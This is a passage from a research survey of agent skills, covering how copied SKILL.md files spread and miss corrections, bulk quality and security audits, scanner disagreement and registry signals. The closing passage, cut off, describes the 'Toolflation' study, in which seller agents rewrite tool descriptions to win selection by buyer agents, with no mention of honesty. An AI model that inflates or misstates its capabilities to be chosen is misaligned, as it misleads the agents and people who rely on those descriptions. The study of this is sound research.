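If a hundred programmers each wrote a React upgrade skill without seeing anyone else's and all chose the same command, that would be decent evidence that the command works. If one programmer wrote the skill and 99 others copied it, only one person chose the command, and perhaps nobody tested it. A user who sees the same instruction in a hundred repositories can easily mistake the second situation for the first. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In some of the models that Bikhchandani and colleagues survey, it makes people more and more certain of a wrong belief, because they count each additional imitator as independent evidence.

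A forgotten fork stays on GitHub just as long as a useful one, so a copy's survival doesn't show that it passed any test. Copies would be better evidence if people tested each one and deleted those that failed.

Even real tests can be less independent than they appear. If n reviewers make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined judgment is worth roughly that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

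independent reviewers. When ρ is zero, ten reviewers count as ten. When it is 1, they count as one, because they all make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this for agents forecasting the answers to 50 questions. Agents that shared a model had an error correlation of about 0.68, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, while a single agent managed 70.2%.

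Using models from different companies may not solve this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such figures depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. Even unrelated models will often agree if some questions are easy and others hard.

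Whether reviewers make the same errors matters more to someone choosing a skill than why they do. If a fault is so well hidden that every reviewer misses it, adding reviewers won't help, even if their models differ. Forecasting is also a different task from reviewing a skill, and the correlation between reviewers' errors could be much lower when they run the skill on different tasks. Ten agents that only read the backup skill might all approve it, while a single agent that restored a backup would find the fault.

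### When wide use exposes a fault

There is also a strong case that popularity helps expose faults. Every use of a skill is a potential test, and a popular skill gets far more of these than its author could run. If a skill fails in 5% of uses and 2% of those failures are reported, the first report takes 100 days on average at 10 uses a day, but less than two and a half hours at 10,000 uses a day.

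Wide use also reveals faults that an author would probably miss. If a skill fails once in 1,000 uses, an author who runs it 20 times has a 2% chance of seeing a failure, while 10,000 uses will produce about ten failures. Users also run the skill with different databases, models and software versions, so they can encounter faults that depend on the setting, the date or the model. If somebody records the outcomes, a popular skill can soon accumulate the 500 runs of each version needed for a reliable comparison.

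The theory of cascades also supports this argument, because cascades go wrong when people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. If everyone could see all the private trial results, the population would eventually settle on the right choice. Even a little shared evidence helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that 1,000 people whose private information is right 75% of the time end up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81 if no test results become public, 0.86 if one does on average, and 0.98 if ten do.

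But more users do not reduce the number of failures before the first report. That number averages 1/q, or 50 failures when users report 2% of them. A popular skill reaches 50 failures sooner, then keeps failing at the same fast rate until a correction reaches its users. Raising q reduces the harm directly. If agents automatically logged half of the failures, the first report would come after two failures on average instead of 50.

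Failure reports alone can't show whether a skill is faulty. Thirty complaints in 100 uses indicate a much higher failure rate than thirty in 100,000, so successes have to be counted too. The agent might also have failed without the skill, which only a no-skill baseline can show. Results must also include the skill's version, because a report about an old copy may not apply to the corrected source.

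Users who pool their results can still settle on a mediocre skill. The survey of cascade research describes a case where everyone sees how well every past choice turned out. If the first option people try works reasonably well, they may all stay with it and never discover that another would have worked twice as well. An open record of outcomes therefore protects users better against a skill that plainly fails than against a mediocre one that keeps them from trying others.

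Popularity is therefore good evidence when people use a skill in varied settings, failures are visible, and somebody records the outcomes where the next user can see them. It is poor evidence when a registry counts only installs, users copy one another's choices, and agents repair failures without reporting them. The react-codeshift command failed visibly, so a shared error log could have exposed it within days of its first uses, but the same log would have recorded the backup skill's runs as successes.

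## What happens to a skill after it is copied

When a skill is widely used, its author may learn of a fault, but a correction helps existing users only if it reaches their copies. In the react-codeshift case, it reached only some of them. Several 2026 studies used the change histories of public GitHub repositories to measure how typical this is.

### How skills travel between repositories

*GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used this collection to work out which repositories had copied from which. It noted that half of the skill files on GitHub are exact copies of another file and, leaving out forks, found 2.19 million cases of a repository acquiring a skill.

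People copied whole collections far more often than they added a single skill, so many owners probably have skills that they never chose individually and may never have read. Seddik treated a single earlier repository as the source of a collection when another repository gained ten or more skill files at once and the earlier one had held at least half of the added files that were already in circulation. Skills can also pass through long chains of copies, and one named web-design-guidelines reached 972 repositories over 12 generations.

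This method is better at showing how skills spread than who wrote them. In 1,534 folders, an installer had recorded where the skill came from. The recorded source had nearly always held the skill earlier, but Seddik's rule identified it in only 26.7% of cases, because the rule usually selects a large catalog instead.

Later edits to a skill seldom reach its copies. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source. Seddik also looked at groups of repositories that held the same version of a skill in the same week. When a group's skill changed, every copy moved to the same new version in only 11.1% of cases. The odds of this were 3.3 times as high when one owner held all the copies.

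Counting exact copies misses many others. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared the headers, prose and code of 137,470 skills separately, and found that 66.8% were closely related to at least one other skill. Exact matching identified 20,016 entries as redundant, while the fuller comparison identified 81,427. In 95.3% of the related pairs, the two skills had different authors. In one pair, the second author had moved all 26 blocks of code out of SKILL.md and into separate files, but left the first author's name in the header. A maintainer searching SKILL.md files for a faulty line of that code would have missed the second skill. Similarity doesn't prove copying, though, since two authors can draw on the same documentation.

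### From the registry into working projects

In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) followed skills from skills.sh into the projects that use them. They tried to retrieve every skill that had at least 20 installs on March 4, 2026, and got 18,463. They then searched GitHub for skills in other projects, leaving out forks, archived repositories, repositories with fewer than ten stars, and any that looked like collections or held more than 18 skills. That left 23,199 skills in 5,876 projects. The sample therefore favors established projects with a few skills each and excludes the forks through which the react-codeshift command mainly spread.

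To link a project's skill to a registry skill, Gao and colleagues first required the same name in both headers. They then compared the two texts:

similarity = 2 × length of the longest common subsequence / combined length of the two texts

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other characters in between. Identical texts score 1. Two skills with the same name counted as linked if they scored at least 0.1. Because this threshold is low, two of the researchers checked 30 pairs that scored between 0.1 and 0.3, and judged 28 to be genuine copying. They found no copying in 30 pairs that scored below 0.1. The method misses renamed skills.

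It produced 3,709 links, and 70.3% of the pairs scored 0.99 or more, meaning the copy was nearly word for word. Gao and colleagues limited the rest of the analysis to the 2,462 copies that concerned software engineering. By May 4, 2026, 1,295 of these (53%) had not changed since the project adopted them. For 40.2% of these unchanged copies, the source had changed in the meantime, so the copy had missed at least one change.

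The other 1,167 copies had changed locally. The source had also changed for 689 of them, and 62.3% of those had diverged from the source instead of incorporating its change.

In the two groups combined, the source changed after adoption for about 1,210 copies, and only about 260 of these (21%) kept up with it, almost the same as Seddik's 20.9%. The close match is partly luck, because the two studies define keeping up differently. But they used different methods on very different samples, and both found that roughly four in five copies fall behind.

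The 62.3% figure is approximate. Gao and colleagues counted a copy as diverged if its similarity to the source was below 0.99 when the source first changed after adoption. A copy that took a correction but kept extensive local edits would therefore count as diverged. A copy could also lack a 60-character correction and still count as matching, because a typical registry skill is roughly 6,500 characters long. The faulty react-codeshift command, for example, is only 38 characters long.

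The format was about seven months old when the study ended, so even the oldest copies had had little time to fall behind the originals.

### Missed changes and missed corrections

A change that a copy misses may not be a correction. Gao and colleagues didn't classify the changes that copies missed, but Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, classified changes to skills in general. They selected repositories with more than three stars and more than three uploads of changes between September 2025 and April 2026, then kept only skill files with more than three commits. The resulting sample had 84,200 skills and 750,898 related commits. To analyze individual changes, they used a subset of 5,628 skills, each with more than ten commits and in a repository with more than 40 stars. A language model labeled the changes, and its labels for the motive matched those of human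 annotators 84% of the time.

Half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked, for example by adding background knowledge or making its description easier for an agent to match. The other half corrected mistakes, adapted the skill to changes elsewhere, or tried to prevent future problems. If copies miss a similar mix of changes, a large share of what they miss is not corrections. But these changes were made to very active skills, which may not be typical.

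Missing some changes may even help, since a revision can break tasks that the previous version handled. Other changes don't matter to the adopter. One project in Gao and colleagues' sample had replaced Hilt, a tool for connecting the parts of an Android app, with a rival called Koin, so it would have had no use for a correction to the Hilt instructions.

However, a copy that matches its source exactly can still be faulty if nobody has corrected the source. The author may not know that it needs correcting, because a skill can go out of date without leaving an error log (*Repo2Skill-Evo*, 2026). The rates above measure how well existing edits spread, so they leave out faults that no one has fixed.

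Programmers had trouble keeping copies current long before skills existed. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) covers 690,500 cases of copying between software projects. Only 4.3% recorded an origin that a later maintainer could trace, and the copied material was typically 155 days old when it arrived. In a separate set of 17,314 commits that had copied code with known security holes, 47% of the copies later received the exact corrected file. The share rises to 84% if any edit that replaced the vulnerable version counts as a fix.

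Seddik compares these figures with the 20.9% for skills, but the code needed security fixes, which usually come with a public warning, while the skill figure covers all edits, including trivial ones. The figure for skills might be better if skill authors also announced serious corrections publicly.

### What adopters rewrite

Most people who fork a skill repository never change their copy. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) listed 67,264 forks of six popular skill repositories for *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*. In about 90% of the forks, the owner uploaded nothing after the first five minutes. After further filtering, Wu and colleagues found 1,126 sets of changes to existing skills, 62% of them in forks of a single repository.

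Owners who changed a skill were mostly fitting it to their own needs. The most common edit, in 18.2% of cases, was to the header, usually to the description. Other edits added steps or rules, translated the text, or adapted the skill to a different agent. Wu and colleagues classed edits as fixes to the instructions in only 8.5% of cases.

Gao and colleagues examined by hand 188 of the altered copies in their sample and recorded which parts the adopters had changed. The table shows these results alongside the share of skills that contained each part, which comes from a separate sample of 180 skills.

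| Part of the skill | Skills that contain it | Altered copies in which it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope, and when to use the skill | 100% | 38.8% |
| Pointers to documents and other resources | 72% | 34.6% |
| How to use tools and scripts | 76% | 30.3% |
| Setting up the environment | 25% | 16.0% |
| Handling failures | 50% | 5.9% |
| Interacting with the user | 63% | 1.6% |
| Monitoring the state of a run | 23% | 0.5% |

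Half of the skills say how to handle failures, so missing instructions alone don't explain the low rate of change there. One likely reason is that adopters fix what visibly breaks. A path to a folder that doesn't exist causes trouble the first time an agent uses the skill. An instruction for recovering from a failed upload matters only when an upload fails, and a bad instruction for monitoring a run may never produce an error. Someone who adopted the backup skill would have to enter their own database name, but would have no obvious reason to change the check that backup.sql is not empty.

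Instructions of this kind may also need less adapting. "Ask before deleting anything" applies equally well in every project, unlike a file path. The study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a fault in these parts is likely to survive each round of copying. Gao and colleagues advise skill authors to write them especially carefully because adopters rarely revise them.

Licenses and authorship claims were the only material that adopters often deleted. Without them, it is harder to trace a copy to its source when something goes wrong.

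Leaving a copy unedited can create a fault too. Seddik found skills in other agents' folders that still named tools available only in Claude Code, checked 56 of these cases by hand, and confirmed all of them. Such a skill may work for its author but fail for an adopter who copies it unchanged.

### How often skills include checks

Good verification steps could let an agent catch some of these faults while it works. But in Huang and colleagues' sample of 84,200 skills, only 35.2% included instructions to verify results, and 49.6% included instructions for what to do if something failed. People had revised all of these skills several times, so the shares could well be lower among skills that have never been revised. The figures also measure only whether a step exists, so the backup skill would count as having verification even though its check can't detect the missing rows.

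Authors seldom revise verification and recovery steps. In the 5,628 most active skills, verification accounted for 4.7% of the changes to individual parts and recovery for 7.1%, compared with 18.6% for the main procedure. Part of the gap arises because fewer skills have verification and recovery steps. After a rough adjustment for this, these steps change at most about three-quarters as often as the main procedure. Gao and colleagues found a much larger difference among adopters, who almost never changed some of these parts.

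Most revision also happens in bursts. Among the 84,200 skills, 83.1% of successive changes came within a week of each other, and only 6.0% came more than a month apart. Long gaps are underrepresented because the study covered a short period, but the pattern suggests that many authors refine a skill briefly and then move on. A change to a tool or a regulation may therefore introduce a fault after the author has stopped paying attention to the skill.

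A change meant to fix a skill may not fix anything, either. Huang and colleagues identified 876 commits meant to improve a skill's security, ran two automatic scanners on the versions before and after each commit, and compared the number of problems each scanner rated high or critical.

| Scanner | Fewer problems | No change | More problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 15.2% | 72.3% | 12.5% |
| Snyk | 10.8% | 81.8% | 7.3% |

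After these changes, Cisco's scanner reported more problems almost as often as it reported fewer. A commit message promising a fix is therefore weak evidence of one. The result doesn't prove that most of the changes were useless, because a scanner can miss a real improvement or flag harmless text. Huang and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions of a skill on the same tasks, which would also help catch ordinary mistakes.

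### Ways to correct a copy

The simplest remedy is an update command. GitHub (2026) introduced one in April as part of its `gh skill` tool. When the tool installs a skill, it records the source repository, the version and a fingerprint (a code that changes whenever the folder's contents do) in the header of SKILL.md. The update command compares the fingerprint with the source and offers any new version. Because the record is stored there, it stays with the skill when someone pastes the folder into another project.

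According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the command asks the user for the source of any skill that has no record of its source, so it can also update older copies if their owners know where the copies came from. Its forced mode replaces local edits with the source's text, which could discourage people who have customized a skill from using that mode.

Vercel's installer also has an update command. An earlier version updated only skills that a user had installed for all their projects and did not track those inside a single project, according to documentation on Mintlify, a host for software manuals. The command now covers both kinds, according to Vercel's current manual, *skills*, which gives a single project as the default place to install them. A team that keeps its skills with the project's files can therefore pass on a correction when one member runs the update and shares the result.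 But as Mintlify's *update system* explains, the earlier command worked from a local list of installed skills, and a pasted folder would not be on that list. Both tools also update skills only when somebody runs the command.

An update fixes a mistake only if the source it comes from has been corrected. If a user installs react-modernization from an uncorrected copy, the tool will compare the installed skill with that copy and find nothing to update, so the skill will appear current even though it still contains the mistake.

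A user can also pin a skill, which keeps it at a chosen version. GitHub's update command skips pinned skills and displays a notice. Pinning protects a working skill from a bad revision, but it also blocks corrections until the user removes the pin. Users also need versions to choose from. Of the marketplaces covered by *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), only ClawHub gave version information, and most of the software engineering skills there had not changed since their first release. A high version number did not guarantee quality, since some skill authors had published repeated releases with no real changes.

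Alerts can prompt users to look for a correction. GitHub's command can list available updates without installing them, and Microsoft's marketplace notifies recipients when an author changes a shared skill. These alerts work only if the skill's source is known. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents a different approach, a system called SkillGuard that monitors the outside facts a skill relies on, such as a web address or a program's version. Simple monitors that treated any changed value as a problem had a false-alarm rate of 40%. SkillGuard accounts for the role each value plays in the skill, and it raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill was still valid. With the best model, it caught 76% of known problems.

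SkillGuard works from the skill's own assumptions, so the owner of a fork or a pasted copy could use this kind of check without knowing where the skill came from. But it is designed to find advice that has gone out of date, so it might miss the fault in the backup skill, which was wrong from the start.

Registries can also warn people away from a skill. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace of skills for using websites, in which software tests the connections every six hours. An unreliable skill becomes "deprecated" and moves down the search results, though the rule for deprecating skills automatically was unfinished. A skill with confirmed failures becomes "disabled" and disappears from search until it passes a new check. These labels protect people searching the marketplace, but they don't change forks or pasted copies outside it.

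The same is true when an author withdraws a skill. According to Mintlify's documentation, the update command in Vercel's tool skips any skill whose repository it can't reach. If the author has removed only the one skill, the documentation advises users to delete it from their list or pin an old version. Pinning an old version could preserve the fault that led the author to withdraw the skill.

Gao and colleagues could not retrieve 1,367 of the 19,830 registry skills they looked up (about 7%), because the owners had deleted the repositories or made them private. Each of these skills had at least 20 installs, so more than 27,000 installs have no public source that could provide a correction.

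| Means of correction | Skill installed with the tool | Fork | Pasted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update command | Yes, when the user runs it | Only if the owner brings in the source's changes | Only if the header records the source or the user supplies it |
| Pinned version | Blocks corrections until the user unpins it | No | GitHub's record of the version stays with the copy |
| Alert about a change at the source | Yes, if the tool or marketplace offers it | Only if the owner follows the source | Only if the source is known |
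| Check of the skill's assumptions | Yes, if the user runs it | Yes, if the owner runs it | Yes, if the owner runs it |
| Deprecation | Warns new users | No | No |
| Withdrawal | The user may have to remove it | No | No |

None of these tools can deliver a correction until somebody finds the fault. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks eight agent systems against a list of functions needed to manage skills. Of its 15 ratings of "partial" or "unestablished", 14 were for recording what happened when an agent used a skill and using the results to revise skills. Most of the systems were much better at supplying skills than at learning from failures.

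Because corrections reach so few copies, checking a skill before it spreads can do more good than fixing it later. Seddik tested this by ranking repositories on data from before April 1, 2026, and then looking at what people copied afterwards. Reviewing the 100 top-ranked repositories and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Reviewers would have had some time to act, since a new skill typically reached few of its eventual adopters in its first week. Seddik flagged skills for features such as bundled programs and risky commands, so the percentages could differ for honest mistakes, though these spread through the same copying.

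## Audits of published skills and the signals shown beside them

Registries hold far too many skills for people to read them all and catch the faulty ones before they spread. Three studies from the summer of 2026 used software to audit skills in bulk. Two found problems in nearly every skill, while the third rated most of its skills well. All three could be right, because each measured something different. None measured how many skills are faulty.

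### Three audits

*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked SKILL.md files against fixed rules. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) checked popular skills for departures from common writing advice. *SkillCorpus* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the skills it was collecting for a library.

| Audit | Skills | Detector | Human check | Main result |
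|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 138,133 files from 20,556 repositories | 31 fixed rules | Constructed test files only | 91.8% broke at least one rule |
| Hong and colleagues | 238 popular skills, one per repository | Scripts for 5 writing problems, a language model for 21 | 53 skills labeled by two researchers (precision 0.79, recall 0.78) | 237 had at least one problem |
| Wang and colleagues | 96,401, filtered from about 821,000 files | A language model's scores for three qualities | None | 58.8% scored at least 0.7 out of 1 |

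Zhang and colleagues kept unpopular and abandoned skills in their sample and removed only exact duplicates. Fourteen of their 31 rules come from the format's specification and Claude Code's documentation, and 89.3% of the files broke at least one of these 14. The other 17 come from research and standards on security and software engineering. A typical file broke two rules.

Many of the violations are minor. The most common one, in 52.3% of files, is a description that leaves out when the agent should use the skill. In 44.3%, the main heading repeats the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens, and 32.1% have too many examples in the body. Another rule is based on a guideline to keep descriptions under 250 characters, although the specification allows 1,024. Zhang and colleagues caution against reading their total as "92% of skills are broken."

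They also didn't check by hand how often their rules misjudge real skills. They wrote two test files for each rule, one with the defect and one without. Every rule distinguished the two files, but this shows only that the rules work on simple examples. Changing the numerical limits had little effect on the total, which was 88.8% with looser limits and 94.6% with stricter ones.

About 14% of the files carried an explicit sign that AI had generated them. These averaged 3.23 defects, compared with 2.34 for the rest. AI may not be the cause of the difference, because an author who leaves such a sign may be careless in other ways too. AI probably also generated many of the unmarked files.

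Hong and colleagues studied skills that were already popular. They started with 133,149 skills on skills.sh, kept English ones that had at least ten downloads a week and came from repositories with at least 8,000 stars, and then picked one per repository. They gathered 26 pieces of advice from 29 online guides and called each violation a "smell," a programmers' word for a sign of a possible problem.

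The average skill had 10.5 smells. The number is high partly because 20 of the 26 smells are omissions, and few skills contain everything that the guides recommend. Of the skills, 94% did nothing to discourage the agent from skipping required steps, 77% gave it no way to ask a person for input, and 69% had no loop for checking results. A skill for a simple task may need none of these safeguards. Another smell, present in 62% of the skills, is requiring the agent to follow an exact series of commands, which some tasks need.

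The model's findings mostly matched those of the two researchers, but the rates for individual smells are less certain. The researchers found that 57% of the 53 skills they reviewed lacked an output template they needed, while the model flagged this problem in only 25% of the full sample. Among the 142 skills that had changed since they were first published, Hong and colleagues found no evidence that any smell became less common over time.

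SkillCorpus scores skills on utility (a clear description), robustness (coherent instructions that deliver what the description promises) and safety. A skill also gains points if other skills from the same source scored well, or if it includes scripts. The results look better than those of the other two audits, mainly because it is much easier for a skill to give a general impression of quality than to meet a list of 26 or 31 separate requirements. Wang and colleagues also removed unreadable files and duplicates before scoring, which raised the results further.

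### Why a defect is not a fault

The backup skill would lose the user's data, but it would probably pass all 31 fixed rules. It is short, its description says when to use it, and it contains no passwords, changelogs or unfinished notes. A skill that repeats its name as a heading and ends with a long list of past changes breaks two rules, but it may work perfectly.

Tidying a skill can even make a fault harder to suspect. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small OpenAI model 200 defective skills and a list of each one's defects, the model fixed 58.4% of the defects and introduced few new ones. They didn't run the repaired skills, so they couldn't tell whether any worked better.

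Some defects do affect users. For example, an agent may never load a skill if its description doesn't say when to use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a keyword search over the descriptions of about 20,000 skills. When a skill's description followed the rules, the search ranked that skill first for 88.5% of queries, compared with 82.6% when it didn't. Agents usually choose skills with a language model, which may be less affected by a poor description. The test also doesn't cover skills that load and then mislead the agent, which is a different problem.

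Audits that appear to count the same thing can report different rates. *Inside the Skill Market*, a study of 11,497 software engineering skills, found instructions for verifying results in 73.7% of them. Huang and colleagues found such instructions in 35.2% of the frequently revised skills they studied, and Hong and colleagues found a loop for checking results in about 31% of the popular skills they studied. The studies differ in both their samples and their definitions. A line that tells the agent to run the tests could count as verification in one study but not in another that requires a cycle of checking and correcting. None of the three studies established whether the checks work.

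Finding faulty skills requires running them. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues ran any. Wang and colleagues ran some of theirs, using a search system to choose up to two skills for each of 407 tasks from three benchmarks. Agents attempted every task with and without the skills, which helped on average. But the quality score did not predict whether an agent would pass a task. All the correlations were weaker than 0.1, and none was statistically significant.

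The search system also used the quality score to rank skills, so the agents may have received few low-scoring ones, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the improvement correlated more strongly with how closely the skill matched the task, at between 0.31 and 0.40 on the 83 tasks in one collection where Wang and colleagues could measure this.

One of the failures shows why scoring only a skill's text can miss so much. The task was to change an exchange rate in an Excel table embedded in a PowerPoint slide. Without a skill, the agent unpacked the file layer by layer, changed the cell and passed all eight checks. With two well-made skills for Office files, it followed their instructions for opening ordinary spreadsheets and presentations, which don't work on an embedded table, and never managed to replace the table. A reviewer could have read both skills closely without finding an error,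 because the problem appeared only when the agent applied them to this file.

Filtering the library seemed to help. With the best combination of model and agent software, agents passed 22.6% of one set of tasks using the filtered library and 14.9% using the raw files. The difference is about seven tasks in a single run, so it could be partly luck. It is also weak evidence about the quality scores, because Wang and colleagues removed unreadable files, duplicates, unsafe skills and skills with unsuitable licenses, but not skills that scored badly.

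### What security scanners agree on

Security companies began auditing skills before anyone audited their quality, and their results show how unreliable static checks can be. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a possible vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills they examined. Later studies compared several scanners and got very different rates. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Malicious Or Not* that scanners flagged between 3.8% and 27.3% of the skills they examined on skills.sh, and between 16.7% and 41.9% on ClawHub.

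The scanners also flagged different skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills, of which 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner. Of those 8,402, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 33 skills were flagged by all five.

Many alarms come from features that are normal in some kinds of skill. Zhang and colleagues found 108 complaints about mistaken security flags on ClawHub, 63 of which concerned flags set off by patterns resembling passwords or access keys in legitimate security-auditing skills. Wang and colleagues checked 100 skills by hand and found that several of their text patterns for suspicious content were wrong more than 90% of the time, so they did not use those patterns to remove skills.

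Knowing what a skill is for can settle many of these cases. Holzbauer and colleagues used a model to compare the skill with the rest of its repository in 2,887 cases that two methods had both flagged, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The model had only extracts from each repository and could have missed something, but two researchers inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them harmless.

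In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 6,306 of the 6,309 skills in their sample in an isolated environment to learn what each could expose to harm, such as private files or access keys. They did not measure whether each skill did its job. Some of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which makes the scanner the team used.

Reading the files and running the skills produced different lists of risky skills. One method or the other found a risk in 3,339 skills, but both found one in only 978. For example, half of the skills appeared able to run shell commands, but the researchers recorded shell use in only about 8% of the runs. A single run follows just a few of the paths through a skill's instructions. A test for ordinary mistakes would have the same limitation, and could easily miss a bad instruction for recovering from a failed upload.

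Pandey and colleagues also found that, of the 2,871 skills that declared a dependency on other software, 99% left the version of at least one dependency open. If the developers of that dependency change how it works, the skill can break without an attack or any edit to the skill itself.

### What stars, installs and listings count

GitHub users star whole repositories, so the star count beside a skill such as react-modernization applies to its entire collection. Among the skills.sh skills that Holzbauer and colleagues examined, 7,725 came from just 528 repositories with more than 1,000 stars each, while only 755 skills had more than 1,000 installs of their own. Some repositories earned their stars for something other than skills. React's repository contains a 24-line skill named verify, but most people who starred the repository were surely interested in the library.

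Install counts are recorded for each skill, but they are weak evidence that anyone has reviewed it. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, skills.sh adds a skill to its directory when someone installs it using the command-line tool with usage reporting on. The author doesn't have to submit the skill, and nobody has to approve it. The counts probably leave out many copies, because people can fork a repository or paste a folder without using the tool.

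Installs are concentrated in a small part of the directory. Those 755 skills were only 1.2% of the 62,219 that Holzbauer and colleagues examined. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) grouped the 40,285 skills listed on skills.sh on February 5, 2026, by purpose. Web search skills made up 1.4% of the listings but averaged 1,268 installs each, about eight times the overall average. Multiplying each group's average by its number of skills suggests that web search accounted for roughly 12% of all installs. An average can't show whether many web search skills were popular or only one or two.

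Infrastructure skills, which set up and deploy software, were the largest group, with 24% of listings, and averaged 114 installs. Ling and colleagues suggest that programmers can easily write and share skills for their own routines, which leaves users with many close substitutes.

Duplicates make a directory look more varied than it is. Ling and colleagues found that 46.3% of skills in the same sample shared a name with at least one other listing, when differences in capitalization and special characters were ignored. A few names appeared more than 100 times. Skills with the same name can have different contents, so these figures don't measure how many skills have identical text.

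SkillCorpus provides a stricter measure of duplication. After removing unreadable and unsuitable files, Wang and colleagues had 283,844 skills. They discarded 169,465 whose text or name duplicated another skill's and a further 13,268 near-duplicates, which left 36% of the skills. The skills came from many overlapping sources, so a single registry could contain a smaller share of duplicates.

Duplicates clutter search results and scatter the evidence about a skill. If ten listings of the same skill each get a tenth of its users, each will also get about a tenth of the failure reports. An author who corrects one listing may never hear about the others. Listings can also outlast the skills. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download skills from the marketplaces they studied, 21,800 were no longer in the repositories that were supposed to contain them.

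### Scores and badges

Some registries also publish quality scores, which seem more informative than popularity because they rate the skill itself. According to *Inside the Skill Market*, SkillHub scores skills on security, practicality, output quality, clarity, ease of maintenance and innovation. Most scores for software engineering skills were near the top of the scale. Even in innovation, the lowest-scoring category, only 6% scored five or less.

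SkillNet rates skills as good, average or poor in five categories, and almost none of the ratings are poor. For safety, 81.9% of the skills were rated good and the rest average. Only 0.5% received a poor rating for executability, which is supposed to indicate whether an agent can reliably run the skill.

A rating that almost every skill passes can't filter out many faulty ones. Suppose that 30% of the skills in a registry are faulty, and that these include every skill with a poor executability rating. If a user avoided all the poorly rated skills, 29.6% of the remaining ones would still be faulty. The difference between good and average ratings could be more useful, particularly for completeness, where 44.3% of the skills were rated only average, usually because they lacked setup instructions, had unclear inputs and outputs, or gave no guidance for handling failures.

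The scores may be bunched because most of the skills are good, but they mainly reflect whether a skill looks safe, clear and complete, and a model can easily write text that meets those standards. The tidy but questionable engineering skills that GW OSPO described could score well on a scale like SkillHub's. The poor executability ratings mostly involved missing scripts, undefined tools and incomplete code, which a reader can find without running anything. The experiments in the next section test a separate question, whether a model can tell a useful skill from a harmful one by reading it.

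Many skills have no score at all. SkillsMP, which supplied 46.3% of the skills in *Inside the Skill Market*, provides no evaluations.

A passing security badge shows only that a scanner found no sign of the dangers it looks for, which may be less than a user assumes. The result can also depend on which scanner the registry uses. ClawHub displays findings from two scanners, VirusTotal and Nvidia's SkillSpector, and for 28.7% of its software engineering skills, only one of them reported something suspicious.

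A skill's badge can also change when the skill itself hasn't. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, they got the same verdict only 84% of the time. Most of the changes were in how severely the scanner rated skills it already considered suspicious, but two skills went from harmless to flagged.

### Popularity and usefulness

None of these audits compared stars or installs with how much a skill improves an agent's results. Such a test would run popular and unpopular skills for the same job on the same tasks and compare each with a no-skill baseline. *SkillsVote* (2026), which describes a system for managing large skill collections, takes the view that names, descriptions and popularity are no evidence of how a skill performs when an agent runs it.

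The audits show a mixed relationship between popularity and other qualities. Skills in popular repositories seem less likely to have defects. Of the 2,406 skills in Zhang and colleagues' sample that came from repositories with at least 10,000 stars, 17% had no detected defects, compared with 8% of the whole sample. The other 83% of skills from these popular repositories had at least one.

Scanners flag popular skills slightly less or slightly more often than skills overall, depending on how popularity is measured. Of all the skills.sh skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' comparison, 19.3% were flagged by at least one scanner. The share was 16.2% among skills with more than 1,000 installs and 21.4% among those in repositories with more than 1,000 stars. Most flags are probably false alarms, so neither difference is strong evidence of a difference in real danger.

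Pandey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between stars and signs of malicious intent on SkillsMP. On ClawHub, such signs were less common among the most downloaded skills (2.0%) than among the least downloaded in their sample (4.6%). But on both sites, popular skills were more likely to have access that could cause serious harm if something went wrong, probably because they do more. That may make them more useful, but an honest mistake in one can also do more damage.

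These comparisons use different samples and rough categories, so they can't rule out a link between popularity and usefulness. But they show that a popular skill can still have the problems that audits look for. Every skill in Hong and colleagues' sample had regular downloads and came from a repository with thousands of stars, and all but one had at least one smell.

### When agents advertise to other agents

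Descriptions are another signal, and agents rely on them more than people do because agents choose a skill before reading its instructions. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models write descriptions to get tools chosen. Their experiment used commercial tools for collecting data from Amazon and Instagram, not skills.

For each site, they took ten real tools, all described as offering its data. They wrote 360 questions, each asking for one detail about one product or account, such as a price or follower count. Before the experiment, they ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which tools could actually answer each question.

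Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description. The seller saw the tool's original description, the inputs it accepted and one real example of its output. It also saw every competitor's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions were to get its tool selected more often, and they didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. Buyer agents then chose a tool for each question. They saw only the descriptions, in random order, with no prices, company names or usage counts.

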